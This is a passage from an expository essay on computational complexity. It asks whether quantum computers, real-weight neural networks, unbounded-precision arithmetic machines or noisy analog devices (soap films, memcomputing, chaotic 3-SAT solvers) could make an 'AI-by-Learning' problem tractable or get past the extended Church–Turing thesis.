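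If a Turing machine needs the square of the number of steps a phone takes, $n^2$ steps become $n^4$. Squaring a polynomial always gives another polynomial, and squaring $2^n$ gives $4^n$, which is still exponential. The phone can imitate the Turing machine with hardly any slowdown, so a problem is tractable on one exactly when it is tractable on the other.

Theorists have proved similar results for many pairs of digital machines, but defining a machine precisely doesn't guarantee such a proof. The thesis as a whole is not a theorem, because it depends on what counts as "reasonable". For example, a computer that multiplies any two whole numbers in one step, however long they are, could start with 2 and reach a number with about $10^{30}$ binary digits in a hundred steps by repeated squaring. In 1974 Juris Hartmanis and Janos Simon showed that a machine of this kind, if it can also compare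 numbers digit by digit, solves every problem in PSPACE in polynomial time.

A sound objection to this machine is that no physical device can process $10^{30}$ digits in one step. Theorists therefore usually count an operation as more steps when the numbers involved are longer, which removes the machine's advantage. Calling the machine unreasonable merely because it is so powerful would be circular.

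The invariance thesis lets cognitive scientists study how hard a mental task is without knowing how neurons carry it out. Van Rooij and colleagues give the example of sorting, which brains, computers, water pipes and groups of people can all do. If the thesis applied to everything that computes, the tractability of sorting would hardly depend on which of these did it.

### From defined machines to physical ones

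The extended Church–Turing thesis makes the wider claim that a classical computer can efficiently simulate any physical computer. Mathematics alone can't settle this claim because it depends on what the laws of physics allow, whereas the invariance thesis only compares abstract models of machines.

The thesis was a plausible guess for classical physics, because a computer can simulate moving wheels or electric currents by calculating their state at one moment, then a tiny moment later, and so on. In 1986 Anastasios Vergis, Kenneth Steiglitz and Bradley Dickinson proved a version of the thesis for analog machines that obey sufficiently well-behaved differential equations. If the thesis holds for all of physics, a problem that is intractable for classical computers is intractable for every machine anyone could build, and no machine falls under Walsh's exception.

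Quantum computers are the leading challenge to the thesis. The obvious way to simulate one is to store a number, called an amplitude, for every combination of 0s and 1s that measuring its qubits could produce. The amplitude determines how likely that combination is. Fifty qubits have $2^{50}$ amplitudes, which would fill about 18 million gigabytes, and each extra qubit doubles the total. A hundred qubits have about $10^{30}$ amplitudes.

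The length of this list does not by itself refute the thesis. Fifty ordinary coins also have $2^{50}$ possible outcomes, each with its own probability, but a classical computer can imitate them by picking heads or tails at random fifty times, without writing down the probabilities. Quantum amplitudes are harder to imitate because they can be negative. Two ways of reaching the same outcome can cancel, so a simulation that follows just one of them at random can produce an outcome that should never occur. Shor's factoring algorithm uses such cancellations. Some quantum computations still have fast classical simulations, and nobody has proved that the others don't.

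Quantum computers challenge the extended thesis more seriously than other exotic machines do because they seem to need only known physics. In *Computability and Complexity of Unconventional Computing Devices*, Broersma, Stepney and Wendin (2017) examined claims that various unusual devices can compute uncomputable functions or solve NP-complete problems in polynomial time. They found that all of these claims relied on some unphysical resource. A quantum computer could refute the extended thesis by factoring large numbers efficiently, which requires neither ability.

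Many theorists would then replace the classical computer in the thesis with a quantum one. Under the revised thesis, a quantum computer can simulate any physically realisable computer with at most polynomial slowdown. Anyone using it to argue that a problem is intractable for every physical machine would have to show that the problem is intractable for quantum computers.

Quantum computers don't contradict the ordinary Church–Turing thesis, which is that a Turing machine can compute anything a step-by-step procedure can, given unlimited time. A classical computer can calculate a quantum computer's amplitudes one after another, even if there are $10^{30}$ of them. This would take impractically long, but it would finish, so quantum computers can't compute any function that Turing machines can't.

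Refuting a physical version of the ordinary Church–Turing thesis would take hypercomputation. One proposal is the Zeno machine, which does its first step in half a second and each later step in half the time of the one before. After one second it would have done infinitely many steps, so it could determine whether any given program ever stops. As Broersma and colleagues point out, its parts would have to move faster than relativity allows or become so small that quantum effects took over. The 144th step would be shorter than the Planck time, about $5 \times 10^{-44}$ seconds, below which physicists have no established theory. Another proposal uses a curved spacetime in which infinite time passes for the computer while only a finite time passes for an observer. The computer would have to keep working forever and would need unlimited memory.

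The philosopher Jack Copeland argues that experiments have to decide whether such machines can exist. Konstantine Arkoudas replied that this is a category error, because a physical process counts as a computation only under an interpretation, and physics doesn't supply one. He may be right about the concept of computation, but once people have agreed how to read a device's output, whether its answers are right depends on the device.

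### Ingenia with a quantum computer

Suppose Ingenia had a polynomial-time method for AI-by-Learning that ran on a quantum computer. The classical proof uses the learner as a subroutine and tests the resulting programs. A quantum computer can do this too, with at most polynomial overhead. The whole procedure would then be a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for Perfect-vs-Chance.

Because Perfect-vs-Chance is NP-hard, every problem in NP would lie inside BQP. Hirahara's reduction uses randomness and quantum computers sometimes err, but the argument still works because quantum computers can generate random bits and repetition makes errors rare. Giving the learner more information than samples wouldn't change this conclusion. Perfect-vs-Chance remains NP-hard even for a computer that gets the circuit generating the samples, so the procedure could give the learner that circuit.

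This is a contradiction only if we assume that NP does not lie inside BQP. The original proof assumes only that NP does not lie inside BPP, which is a weaker assumption because BQP contains BPP. If BQP does not contain NP, Ingenia would have no tractable method on either kind of computer. If BQP contains NP but BPP does not, the original theorem would still be true, but a quantum Ingenia might have a tractable method. Few theorists expect NP to lie inside BQP, but nobody has ruled it out.

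The same proof works for other machines if they can also do the ordinary sampling and testing, and if the learner still outputs a classical program of limited length.

| Ingenia's machine | What a tractable learner would imply | Is this a contradiction? |
|---|---|---|
| Classical, with randomness | NP lies inside BPP | Yes, if NP is not inside BPP |
| Quantum | NP lies inside BQP | Yes, if NP is not inside BQP |
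| Classical, with a polynomial-length hint | NP lies inside P/poly | Yes, if NP is not inside P/poly |
| Able to multiply numbers of any length in one step | The machine can solve NP-hard problems | No, because it can do so anyway |

Under these conditions, the proof applies to any new kind of machine that cannot solve NP-hard problems in polynomial time, even if it is faster than classical computers at factoring or simulating molecules.

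A machine that could solve NP-hard problems would also make a simple version of AI-by-Learning tractable. Suppose each situation had only one right behaviour, and Ingenia wanted a program of at most 10,000 bits. There are about $2^{10001}$ candidates, but each one that is wrong in more than 1% of situations is so unlikely to match 700,000 random samples that probably none of them would. Ingenia could therefore use the machine to find a program that fits the samples and runs within a set time. A proposed program is quick to check, so a machine that solves NP-hard problems could do this search.

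Changing the machine doesn't answer Guerzhoy's objection, however. He quotes the appendix of the original paper as requiring a learner that works "regardless of the distribution". The quantum version of the proof would show that every tractable quantum learner fails on some distribution. It would leave open whether a quantum learner fails on human behaviour, just as the classical version does for classical learners. A quantum or classical computer that couldn't solve NP-hard problems might still learn to imitate people.

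### Programs too short to hold the keys

A quantum learner might also produce a quantum program. In the "chance" case of Perfect-vs-Chance, no classical program of length at most k does noticeably better than guessing, but this guarantee does not cover quantum programs. If a short quantum program could do better, a high score would no longer prove that the "perfect" case was true, and the procedure would fail.

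Hirahara's proof appears to exclude short quantum programs as well, though this is an inference from the proof and not a published theorem. The "chance" case covers classical programs however slow they are, including one made up of a quantum simulator followed by the text of the quantum program. This program may take exponentially longer to run than the quantum program it simulates.

The combined program is slightly longer than the quantum one because it includes the simulator. Van Rooij and colleagues use the same limit k in both cases, so the extra length could put it just over the limit. Hirahara's original theorem allows for a longer program. If the perfect program has length at most s, the "chance" case excludes all programs up to length $s \cdot n^{\varepsilon}$. As n grows, ε shrinks, but so slowly that the factor $n^{\varepsilon}$ still grows without limit. The simulator has a fixed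 length, so the combined program falls within this larger limit once n is large enough.

Quantum programs can also give different answers on different runs, while the programs that Hirahara excludes are deterministic. The simulator can stay deterministic by calculating the probability that the quantum program answers 1, and answering 1 whenever that probability is above some cut-off. With at least one cut-off, the simulator is right at least as often as the quantum program is on average. For a quantum program that is right 51% of the time, eight extra bits are enough to record a cut-off that keeps the simulator right more than 50.6% of the time. More precise cut-offs need only a few more bits.

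Even a machine that solves the halting problem wouldn't help a program in the "chance" case. In Hirahara's hard cases, secrets are hidden with long random keys, and a program can't recover a secret without the keys of a suitable group of people. A halting-problem machine that existed before anyone chose the keys doesn't contain them, so the program would still have to store them. Hirahara notes that the reduction for a related problem, about short and fast programs that fit incomplete data, works for every such black box. Ingenia could still use a halting-problem machine to escape the contradiction, but only because the machine would solve NP-hard problems during the search for a program.

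An adjustable part with unlimited precision could make the procedure fail. Suppose any two of Ann, Bob and Carol can recover a secret together, and the length limit leaves room for only one key, so no program within the limit can do better than guess. Now suppose Ingenia can build an analog device with a voltage that has infinitely many usable digits. Those digits could encode all three keys, and the device would recover the secret every time. If the voltage counts as a single part, the device's description is short enough to meet the limit. The procedure would then get a perfect score even in the "chance" case, so it could no longer tell the two cases apart.

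Setting the voltage would not require solving an NP-hard problem either. Gaussian elimination can use the samples to find a rule that works in polynomial time, and Ingenia could store the whole rule in the voltage. Such a device would therefore escape the proof by making the length limit meaningless, rather than by solving NP-hard problems.

I don't think this gives analog computers much advantage over digital ones. A classical Ingenia with a looser length limit could store the same rule in ordinary memory, which is easier to build than hardware that holds infinitely precise voltages.

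The loophole also closes if the voltage has limited precision. Broersma and colleagues point out that an analog-to-digital converter turns analog precision into a range of digital values, so precision amounts to memory. A voltage read to twenty binary digits holds twenty bits, so a device with a thousand such voltages holds 20,000 bits. A classical program can include those bits and simulate the device. If the length limit counts those bits, the "chance" case excludes the device, as it does any other program too short to hold the keys.

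## Analog computers with exact real numbers

Theorists have studied ideal machines that set, store and read quantities with infinitely many digits. Some can solve NP-hard problems in polynomial time, or even problems that no Turing machine can solve. Others are no more powerful than a digital computer.

### Shannon's analog computer

Claude Shannon worked as an operator on the differential analyser, which Bush (1931) introduced in *The Differential Analyzer*. In 1941 Shannon published a mathematical model of it, the general-purpose analog computer. The model is a circuit of four kinds of unit. One outputs a constant, one adds, one multiplies, and the last, the integrator, accumulates its input over time. In Bush's machine, an integrator was a small wheel resting on a spinning disc. The farther the wheel sat from the disc's centre, the faster it turned. If the wheel's distance from the centre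 represented a car's speed, its total rotation represented how far the car had gone.

Feedback lets such a circuit solve an equation. Take a weight on a spring whose acceleration is always equal and opposite to its displacement. One integrator turns acceleration into velocity, and another turns velocity into position. A multiplier then flips the sign of the position and sends it back to the first integrator as the acceleration. If $y_1$ is the position and $y_2$ the velocity, the circuit obeys

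$$y_1' = y_2, \qquad y_2' = -y_1.$$

Starting from position 0 and velocity 1, its two outputs trace out $\sin t$ and $\cos t$.

Shannon realised that these circuits produce only solutions of equations of the form $y' = p(y)$, where y stands for all the circuit's variables and p for a list of polynomials. Bournez, Graça and Pouly (2016) recount in *Polynomial Time Corresponds to Solutions of Polynomial Ordinary Differential Equations* that Shannon's machine had to output f(t) at time t, so it could not take longer on a harder input. Later researchers let the input set the starting values and let the output converge to the answer. With these changes, the machine computes the same functions as a Turing machine, though it was harder to determine how fast it computes them.

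### One weight with infinitely many digits

Siegelmann and Sontag (1994), in *Analog Computation via Neural Networks*, studied the speed of a different analog machine, a recurrent neural network. It has a fixed number of neurons, each of which holds a number between 0 and 1. At each step, neuron i updates its value $x_i$ by the rule

$$x_i(t+1) = \sigma\Big(\sum_j a_{ij}x_j(t) + \sum_j b_{ij}u_j(t) + c_i\Big).$$

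Here the $u_j$ are the inputs, and $a_{ij}$, $b_{ij}$ and $c_i$ are fixed weights. The function σ replaces numbers below 0 with 0 and numbers above 1 with 1, and leaves other numbers unchanged.

If every weight is a rational number, the network and a Turing machine can simulate each other with at most polynomial slowdown. A neuron can store the machine's whole tape as the digits of one number, but this gives the network no storage advantage because a Turing machine's tape is also unlimited.

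If its weights can be any real numbers, a network running in polynomial time can solve exactly the problems in P/poly, the class that allows a hint for each input length. A single irrational weight can store all the hints. Siegelmann and Sontag make each hint a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that solves the problem for inputs of one length, and they write the circuits one after another as the weight's base-9 digits. An 8 starts a new circuit, a 6 a new layer and a 0 a new gate, while 2s and 4s describe each gate. For example, 022242 is a NOT gate connected to the second of three inputs. Given an input of length n, the network reads the digits until it reaches the nth circuit, copies that circuit and runs it. About 1,000 neurons are enough for any problem in P/poly, and only the one weight has to change from problem to problem.

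To read the digits, the network has to remove them one at a time. Suppose the number is q = 0.604… in base 9. Multiplying by 9 gives 6.04…. To remove the 6, nine neurons compute $\sigma(9q - j)$ for j from 0 to 8, and the network alternately adds and subtracts their outputs. The first six outputs are all 1 and cancel in pairs, the seventh is 0.04…, and the last two are 0, so the total is 0.04…, the rest of the number. The encoding uses only even digits, which leaves gaps between the possible values, so the network never has to distinguish two almost equal numbers.

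The same network cannot solve anything outside P/poly in polynomial time. An error in a weight grows by at most a fixed factor at each step. If that factor is 10, the error after 1,000 steps is at most $10^{1000}$ times larger, so the output is still right if the weights are correct to somewhat more than 1,000 decimal places. The number of digits needed is proportional to the number of steps, and a digital computer given those digits as a hint can simulate the run.

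Since the hints need not be computable, one weight could record, for every n, whether the nth computer program ever stops. Siegelmann and Sontag defend such weights by comparing them to resistances and friction coefficients, which may be neither computable nor exactly measurable but still affect what a system does in the long run. Broersma and colleagues object that arguing this way confuses a model with the thing it describes. For example, models of animal populations use real numbers, even though the number of animals is always a whole number.

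Even if a physical constant had infinitely many meaningful digits, they would help only if they happened to encode the right circuits. To set the weight deliberately, someone would have to find those circuits first. Real-valued weights would therefore be of limited help to Dr. Ingenia, whose difficulty is finding a program, not storing it.

### Why a hint probably isn't enough for NP-hard problems

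Although a real-weight network can solve some uncomputable problems, theorists don't expect it to solve subset sum in polynomial time. The hint for length n has to work for all $2^n$ inputs of that length. A list of all the answers would work, but for n = 100 it would be about $10^{30}$ bits long, and the network can't read a list of exponential length in polynomial time. A polynomial-length hint would need to contain something much more compact, such as a fast general method. With exponential time, Siegelmann and Sontag's networks can read the full list, so they can solve every yes-or-no problem.

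Nobody has proved that no such hint exists. The main evidence against one is a theorem by Richard Karp and Richard Lipton about the polynomial hierarchy, a series of classes that starts with NP. A problem in NP asks whether something exists, such as a subset with the right total. Problems higher up alternate "there is" with "for every", as in whether White has a move such that, for every reply by Black, White has another move that wins. Theorists expect each extra alternation to add problems that the lower levels don't contain. Karp and Lipton proved that if P/poly contains NP, all the higher levels collapse into the second.

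To see why, suppose that P/poly contains NP. Then for any NP problem and input length, there is a small circuit that finds a solution whenever one exists. Take a question with three layers: is there a w such that for every x there is a y that passes some quick test? The answer is yes exactly when there are a w and a small circuit such that, for every x, the circuit's output passes the test. This new question has only two layers. A faulty circuit can't cause a wrong "yes", because the quick test would reject any wrong output.

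In *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality*, Aaronson considers such a collapse almost as implausible as P = NP. Siegelmann and Sontag concluded that their networks are unlikely to solve NP-hard problems in polynomial time. They also showed that letting neurons multiply their inputs, or replacing σ with a smoother function, gives at most a polynomial speed-up. So if Ingenia ran a learning method on such a network to produce an ordinary program, the intractability proof would still apply unless the hierarchy collapses.

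### Huge numbers for the price of one step

Other ideal machines do solve NP-hard problems. In 1979 Arnold Schönhage showed that a machine can solve every problem in NP in polynomial time if it can add, multiply and divide whole numbers of any length in one step each. (Division here drops the remainder.)

Subset sum shows how this is possible. For the numbers 2, 3 and 5, the machine calculates

$$(1 + 1000^2)(1 + 1000^3)(1 + 1000^5) = 1 + 1000^2 + 1000^3 + 2 \cdot 1000^5 + 1000^7 + 1000^8 + 1000^{10}.$$

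Multiplying out the brackets gives one term for each subset, with the subset's total as the exponent. The coefficient of $1000^5$ is 2 because two subsets, {5} and {2, 3}, add up to 5. When the product is written in decimal, each coefficient has its own block of three digits, and the machine can isolate any block by division.

A hundred numbers of thirty digits each require longer blocks, but the machine still needs only about 10,000 operations, because it can compute the large powers by repeated squaring. The final product would have about $3 \times 10^{33}$ digits, and storing it at one digit per atom would take about 60,000 tonnes of carbon. The machine appears to check $2^{100}$ subsets quickly because arithmetic on exponentially many digits counts as only one operation.

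Addition alone lengthens numbers far more slowly than squaring does. Adding a number to itself makes it one binary digit longer, so a hundred additions produce about a hundred digits, while a hundred squarings produce about $10^{30}$.

Shamir (1977), in *Factoring Numbers in O(log n) Arithmetic Steps*, used the same kind of packing to factor a number N in a number of steps proportional to its number of digits. The method depends on computing factorials quickly. In $1001^4$ = 1,004,006,004,001, the blocks 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1 are the numbers of ways to choose none, one, two, three or four things out of four. The middle block gives 4! = 6 × (2!)² = 24. Squaring $1001^4$ gives $1001^8$, whose middle block is 70, and 8! = 70 × (4!)² = 40,320. Each squaring doubles the number whose factorial the machine can compute.

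To factor 91, the machine looks for the smallest i such that 91 divides i!. It can find i by repeatedly halving the range of candidates, because if 91 divides one factorial, it divides all the later ones. Here i is 13, and the greatest common divisor of 13 and 91 is 13, which is a factor of 91.

Shamir presented the method as mainly of theoretical interest, since factoring N with it involves numbers up to about $N^2$ binary digits long. If N is about ten billion, storing the largest of them would take more than 12 million terabytes, while a phone can factor N in a fraction of a second by trying every divisor up to 100,000.

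How powerful these machines are depends heavily on which operations they can do in one step. *Computing with and without arbitrary large numbers* (Brand, 2013) corrects two classic proofs about this. A machine that adds, shifts digits to the left and compares numbers digit by digit solves exactly the problems in PSPACE in polynomial time. If it can also divide, it can solve problems that take a Turing machine far longer than $2^n$ steps, or even $2^{2^n}$. If it also gets any sufficiently large number as an extra input, it can solve every computable problem in a fixed number of steps, however long the input is. The difference is probably due to how well each operation exploits the machine's ability to process any number of digits in one step, rather than to division being so much harder to build into a machine than multiplication.

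Researchers sometimes use this power by accident. *Dynamic Quadtrees and the Real-RAM* (Conradi, 2026) surveys methods for storing points in a quadtree, which repeatedly divides a square into four smaller ones. Ten of the surveyed papers allow exact real coordinates and also assume that a computer can round them, or operate on their digits, in one step. A computer that combines exact arithmetic with one-step rounding can solve every problem in NP in polynomial time. Conradi thinks many of the results may well be true but need different proofs.

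Exact real arithmetic is harder to assess. In the Blum–Shub–Smale model, a machine stores exact real numbers and adds, multiplies or compares them in one step. *On the Complexity of Numerical Analysis*, by Allender, Bürgisser and colleagues, describes the model as providing infinite precision with no extra computation. In polynomial time, such a machine can solve every yes-or-no problem in P/poly, but none outside the version of PSPACE that allows polynomial-length hints.

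If the machine's only built-in constants are 0 and 1, its power amounts to being able to decide quickly whether a given short series of additions, subtractions and multiplications produces a positive number. The number may have exponentially many digits, but a classical computer can quickly test whether it is zero by choosing a random prime and keeping only remainders after division by it, so that no number gets long. However, a remainder doesn't show whether the original number was positive. Allender and colleagues suspected that deciding this is intractable for classical computers, but had no proof.

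*How Fast Can We Multiply Large Integers on an Actual Computer?* (2014) says that the usual rule, which counts more steps for longer numbers in proportion to their length, prevents the worst effects. The rule still counts too few steps for studying multiplication itself, so the paper suggests counting $k^2$ steps for multiplying numbers that fill $k$ memory cells. Even at one step per digit, a machine that does $10^{18}$ steps a second would take about 100 million years to write down the subset-sum product for 100 thirty-digit numbers, whereas exhaustive search would take only 40,000 years.

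### Charging by the length of the curve

Analog circuits that run continuously have no separate steps to count, and the obvious substitute, time on a clock, is easy to cheat. Bournez and colleagues illustrate this with a circuit that obeys $y' = f(y)$. Adding one variable z gives

$$y' = f(y)\,z, \qquad z' = z.$$

If z starts at 1, it grows as $e^t$ and speeds up everything else by the same factor. After t seconds, the new circuit has reached roughly the state that the old one would reach after $e^t$ seconds. A computation that took the old circuit $10^{30}$ seconds would finish in about 69 seconds. Another choice of z can complete an infinitely long run in a finite time, so any problem that these circuits can solve would take only a fixed amount of time.

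The cost appears in z, which would have to reach about $10^{30}$. If it were a voltage, that would be $10^{30}$ volts.

Bournez and colleagues therefore measure the length of the solution curve instead. The circuit's variables are the coordinates of a moving point, and the cost of a computation is the distance that the point travels:

$$\text{length} = \int_0^t \lVert y'(s) \rVert \, ds.$$

Speeding up the computation doesn't shorten the path it follows, and the growth of z also adds to the path's length. The 69-second computation therefore has a length of at least about $10^{30}$.

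With this measure, they proved that polynomial differential equations with rational coefficients, limited to curves of polynomial length, can solve exactly the problems in P. The input determines the starting point. One variable gives the answer by reaching and staying at 1 or above for yes, or −1 or below for no. The curve's length must also grow at least as fast as time passes, which excludes circuits that take exponential time to trace a short curve.

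Bournez and colleagues show that the equations can do everything in P by constructing smooth equations that imitate a Turing machine step by step. They then show that the equations can do no more, using a numerical method that follows the curve closely enough to read the answer, in time polynomial in the curve's length. Although the circuit's variables are exact real numbers, a digital computer that keeps only finitely many digits can do the same work with at most polynomial slowdown.

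The restriction to rational coefficients matters because an arbitrary real coefficient could contain a hint, just like a weight in Siegelmann and Sontag's networks. The choice of curve length matters less, since measuring both the time and the largest value that any variable reaches gives the same class of functions. That measure is also closer to the resources an engineer would have to provide.

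Bournez and colleagues conjecture that every physically realistic macroscopic computer is equivalent to a Turing machine in both what it can compute and how efficiently. Their theorem supports this only for machines that polynomial differential equations describe. Because the conjecture covers only macroscopic computers, it does not rule out an advantage for quantum computers.

### What each machine gets for free

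| Ideal machine | What it doesn't pay for | What it solves in polynomial time |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network with rational weights | Nothing that matters here | P |
| Recurrent network with real weights | Finding the right weights | P/poly |
| Adds, multiplies and divides whole numbers in one step | The length of the numbers | At least NP |
| Polynomial differential equations, charged by the clock | The size of the variables | Everything these equations can solve at all |
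| The same equations, charged by curve length | Nothing that matters here | P |

Aaronson recommends counting every relevant resource before accepting that a machine solves NP-complete problems efficiently. The machines that multiply huge numbers lose their advantage once the digits of those numbers are counted. The real-weight networks need only polynomially many digits, so counting digits doesn't remove their advantage. That advantage comes from digits that must be known in advance, and finding them could take an enormous amount of computation or, for an uncomputable problem, be impossible for any Turing machine.

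## Analog computers with noise and limited energy

A real analog circuit adds noise to every signal, and its components fail if voltages rise too high. Researchers have nevertheless proposed many analog devices for NP-complete problems, and small versions of several have worked. But almost any method can solve a problem with only five numbers, so a small version shows little about how the resources required will grow with the size of the problem.

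### Subset sum as an average voltage

Suppose the numbers are 2, 3 and 5 and the target is 5, which is half their total. Three oscillators produce the waves $\cos 2t$, $\cos 3t$ and $\cos 5t$, and a circuit multiplies them:

$$s(t) = \cos 2t \cdot \cos 3t \cdot \cos 5t.$$

Multiplying two cosines gives two waves, one at the sum of their frequencies and one at the difference. The product of three cosines is therefore an equal mixture of eight waves, one for each choice of signs in ±2 ± 3 ± 5. Six of them have frequencies of 4, 6 or 10 and average to zero over a full period. The other two, from 2 + 3 − 5 and −2 − 3 + 5, have a frequency of zero, so they are constant and the average of s(t) is 2/8, or 0.25. These two sign choices correspond to the two subsets that add up to half the total, {2, 3} and {5}. With 2, 3 and 7, no subset adds up to half the total, so no choice of signs gives zero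 and the average is 0.

The same works for any list of whole numbers, as Asor and Carmi (2015) show in *On Approximating Univariate NP-Hard Integrals*:

$$\frac{1}{2\pi}\int_0^{2\pi} \prod_{k=1}^{n}\cos(a_k t)\,dt = \frac{\text{number of subsets with half the total}}{2^n}.$$

Any other target requires only one extra cosine, whose frequency is the difference between the total and twice the target. A hundred oscillators and about as many multipliers therefore seem to test all $2^{100}$ subsets at once.

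However, each of the $2^n$ waves carries only $1/2^n$ of the signal. If a hundred numbers have just one pair of solutions, the signal's average is $2/2^{100}$, or about $1.6 \times 10^{-30}$ of its peak. If the signal peaks at one volt, someone would have to distinguish $1.6 \times 10^{-30}$ volts from zero.

*Towards a Physical Oracle for the Partition Problem using Analogue Computing* (Rass, 2017) simulated such a circuit with three or four waves and a standard multiplier chip. The averages differed clearly between lists with and without a solution. But the chip's output is typically off by 5 to 50 millivolts. With six numbers and one pair of solutions, the average is 31 millivolts, so the error can already hide the answer unless someone corrects for it. An amplifier would enlarge the error along with the signal. Each additional number halves the signal, so the circuit must be twice as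 accurate.

Averaging readings reduces random noise, but only by a factor of the square root of the number of readings. If the noise in each reading is a millionth of a volt, a hundred numbers require about $4 \times 10^{47}$ readings, which would take $10^{31}$ years at a billion readings a second. Each extra number quadruples this time, whereas it only doubles the time for exhaustive search. According to *P?=NP as minimization of degree 4 polynomial, integration or Grassmann number problem* (2017), a digital computer that calculates the product at random moments and averages the results also has to detect a signal as small as $2^{-n}$.

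The frequencies cause a separate problem because Rass's chip works only up to about 120 kilohertz. All the frequencies have to be reduced by the same factor until they add up to less than that. With 100 numbers of 30 digits each, some of the unwanted waves could then take a billion times the age of the universe to complete one cycle, and until they did, nobody could reliably tell them from a constant voltage.

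In *NP-complete Problems and Physics*, Aaronson (2019) says that methods like this solve NP-complete problems only "implicitly". The answer exists as an average, but estimating that average takes exponentially many samples.

### Memcomputing with waves

Fabio Traversa, Massimiliano Di Ventra and colleagues built a machine that uses waves to solve subset sum, an NP-complete problem. They call the approach memcomputing because the same components store and process information. *Memcomputing NP-complete problems in polynomial time using polynomial resources and collective states* (2014) reports that the machine solves the problem in a single step with polynomial resources. Broersma and colleagues point out that the demonstration used six processing units, too few to show how the machine performs on larger problems.

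In his 2015 blog post *Memrefuting*, Aaronson objected that the machine has both of the cosine circuit's problems. It has to separate exponentially many frequencies, and each carries an exponentially small share of the signal. For n = 1,000, if the lowest frequency were one cycle per second, telling neighbouring frequencies apart would take enough energy to create a black hole. Slowing the waves down instead would make the experiment last longer than the universe.

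The machine's builders had already acknowledged that noise limits its size. They called this a technological limitation of one particular machine and said that error-correcting codes or another encoding could overcome it. Aaronson replied that they had not described any such encoding, and that the limit comes from physics rather than from the quality of the parts. He seems to be right about the wave machine, since doubling the accuracy of its parts lets it handle only about one more number.

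An overlapping group claimed in Scientific American that a memcomputer could handle 100 integers in one second, while a digital computer would need $10^{27}$ seconds. The cryptographer Daniele Micciancio commented on Aaronson's post that the digital figure is far too high. Methods from 1981 take only about $10^{15}$ steps, or a few days at a billion steps a second. An analog machine can look much better than it is when it is compared with exhaustive search.

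A general theorem explains the trouble with frequencies. In *The Complexity of Analog Computation*, Vergis, Steiglitz and Dickinson consider machines that represent each number by the size of a physical quantity, such as a voltage, and assume that a machine can distinguish two values only if they differ by at least some fixed amount. If the number of possible values grows faster than any polynomial, the largest voltage must too. For example, with steps of a millionth of a volt, representing every thirty-digit number would take $10^{24}$ volts. A machine could instead spread the digits over many components, but digital computers already do this.

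### Films and gears that move downhill

Some NP-complete problems, such as 3-SAT, contain no large numbers, so this theorem doesn't apply to them. The usual analog approach is to build a system whose lowest-energy state is the solution and let it settle.

Soap films are the best-known example. A Steiner tree is the shortest network of straight lines connecting a set of points, with extra junctions allowed, and finding one is NP-hard. If someone puts pegs between two glass plates and dips them in soapy water, the film tends to shrink into a short network connecting the pegs. In 2004 Selmer Bringsjord and Joshua Taylor argued that P = NP, reasoning that soap films quickly settle into the shortest network and that a digital computer can efficiently simulate classical physics, including soap films.

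Aaronson ran an experiment after a defender of the idea challenged sceptics to cite one in which soap had failed. He used two glass plates, copper rods and liquid soap, and tried layouts of three to seven pegs. With three or four pegs the film usually formed the shortest network, but it failed more often with more pegs. Dipping the same layout twice could give different networks, some of which didn't connect all the pegs. Sometimes the film formed a triangular bubble, which no Steiner tree contains. Even with four or five pegs, the film could take about ten seconds to relax into a better shape.

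Supporters could blame these failures on badly placed pegs or clumsy hands, and a home experiment with seven pegs can't measure how the time grows as pegs are added. But there was no good reason to expect soap to always find the shortest network. A film stops shrinking when every small change would make it longer, even if a very different network would be shorter. Aaronson compares it to a rock in a mountain crevice, which would have to roll up before it could roll down to the valley. When others replied that soap might still succeed "in principle", Aaronson answered that the equations of classical physics themselves allow a system to get stuck.

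Vergis and colleagues designed a machine of shafts and gears for 3-SAT that avoids the search for the lowest point. All its shafts start at zero, and the gears let one shaft turn forward only if the formula has a solution, so a single push would give the answer. They inferred that the machine must need a more than polynomial amount of torque, time or some other resource, assuming that P ≠ NP and that digital computers can efficiently simulate any analog machine. The second assumption is essentially the extended Church–Turing thesis, so their conclusion can't be evidence for that thesis. Only an experiment or a more detailed physical model could test it.

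### A solver that never gets stuck

Ercsey-Ravasz and Toroczkai (2011), in *Optimization hardness as transient chaos in an analog approach to constraint satisfaction*, found a way around the crevices. Each variable in their 3-SAT solver is a number $s_i$ between −1 (false) and 1 (true). Each condition m has a measure $K_m$ of how badly the current values violate it. For the condition "$x_1$ or not $x_2$ or $x_3$", for example,

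$$K_m = \tfrac{1}{8}(1 - s_1)(1 + s_2)(1 - s_3).$$

This is 0 when any part of the condition is true and 1 when all three are false. Each condition also has a positive weight $a_m$, and the system evolves as

$$\frac{ds_i}{dt} = -\frac{\partial V}{\partial s_i}, \qquad \frac{da_m}{dt} = a_m K_m, \qquad V = \sum_m a_m K_m^2.$$

The first equation moves the variables in the direction that lowers the energy V. The second makes the weight of a violated condition grow exponentially, so if the system gets stuck without a solution, the energy there rises until it moves on. If the formula has a solution, only solutions attract the system permanently.

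In digital simulations of random formulas with 20 to 150 variables, the time in the equations grew as about $N^{1.66}$, where $N$ is the number of variables, so doubling $N$ roughly tripled that time. The formulas had 4.25 conditions per variable, a ratio at which random 3-SAT is especially hard.

The weights, which would be voltages or currents in a circuit, can grow exponentially. If a condition's violation averages 0.1 over 500 units of time, its weight grows by a factor of $e^{50}$, or about $5 \times 10^{21}$. Ercsey-Ravasz and Toroczkai say that their algorithm needs more than polynomial resources because V can fluctuate exponentially, and the number of steps in their digital simulations also grew exponentially. They found that the path of the variables $s_i$ has polynomial length. This doesn't conflict with the theorem by Bournez and colleagues that polynomial-length curves can solve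 only problems in P, because the length in that theorem includes the movement of every quantity, including the weights.

Supporters of the solver accept that its energy use can grow exponentially. According to *Efficient Analog Circuits for Boolean Satisfiability* (2016), such circuits "essentially convert time costs into energy costs", and the weights do not always have to grow exponentially. Using more energy to save time could be worthwhile for problems of moderate size, but it can't make 3-SAT tractable, because the energy needed grows exponentially and soon exceeds any supply.

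Noise is a second threat because the solver's motion is chaotic, so tiny disturbances grow quickly. In *Noise resilience of deterministic analog combinatorial optimization solvers*, Gneiting, Khoyratee and colleagues (2025) simulated the solver with random kicks added to its motion, using 5,000 solvable formulas at each size from 40 to 400 variables. Once the kicks exceeded a certain strength, the success rate fell exponentially with the number of variables, $N$. Their fitted curve predicts that the solver would solve only about one in 10,000 formulas with 1,000 variables. With weaker kicks, it should work up to about 4,500 variables, after which the noise has to shrink roughly as $1/\sqrt{N}$. However, they assumed no noise in the weights, which are the quantities that grow exponentially.

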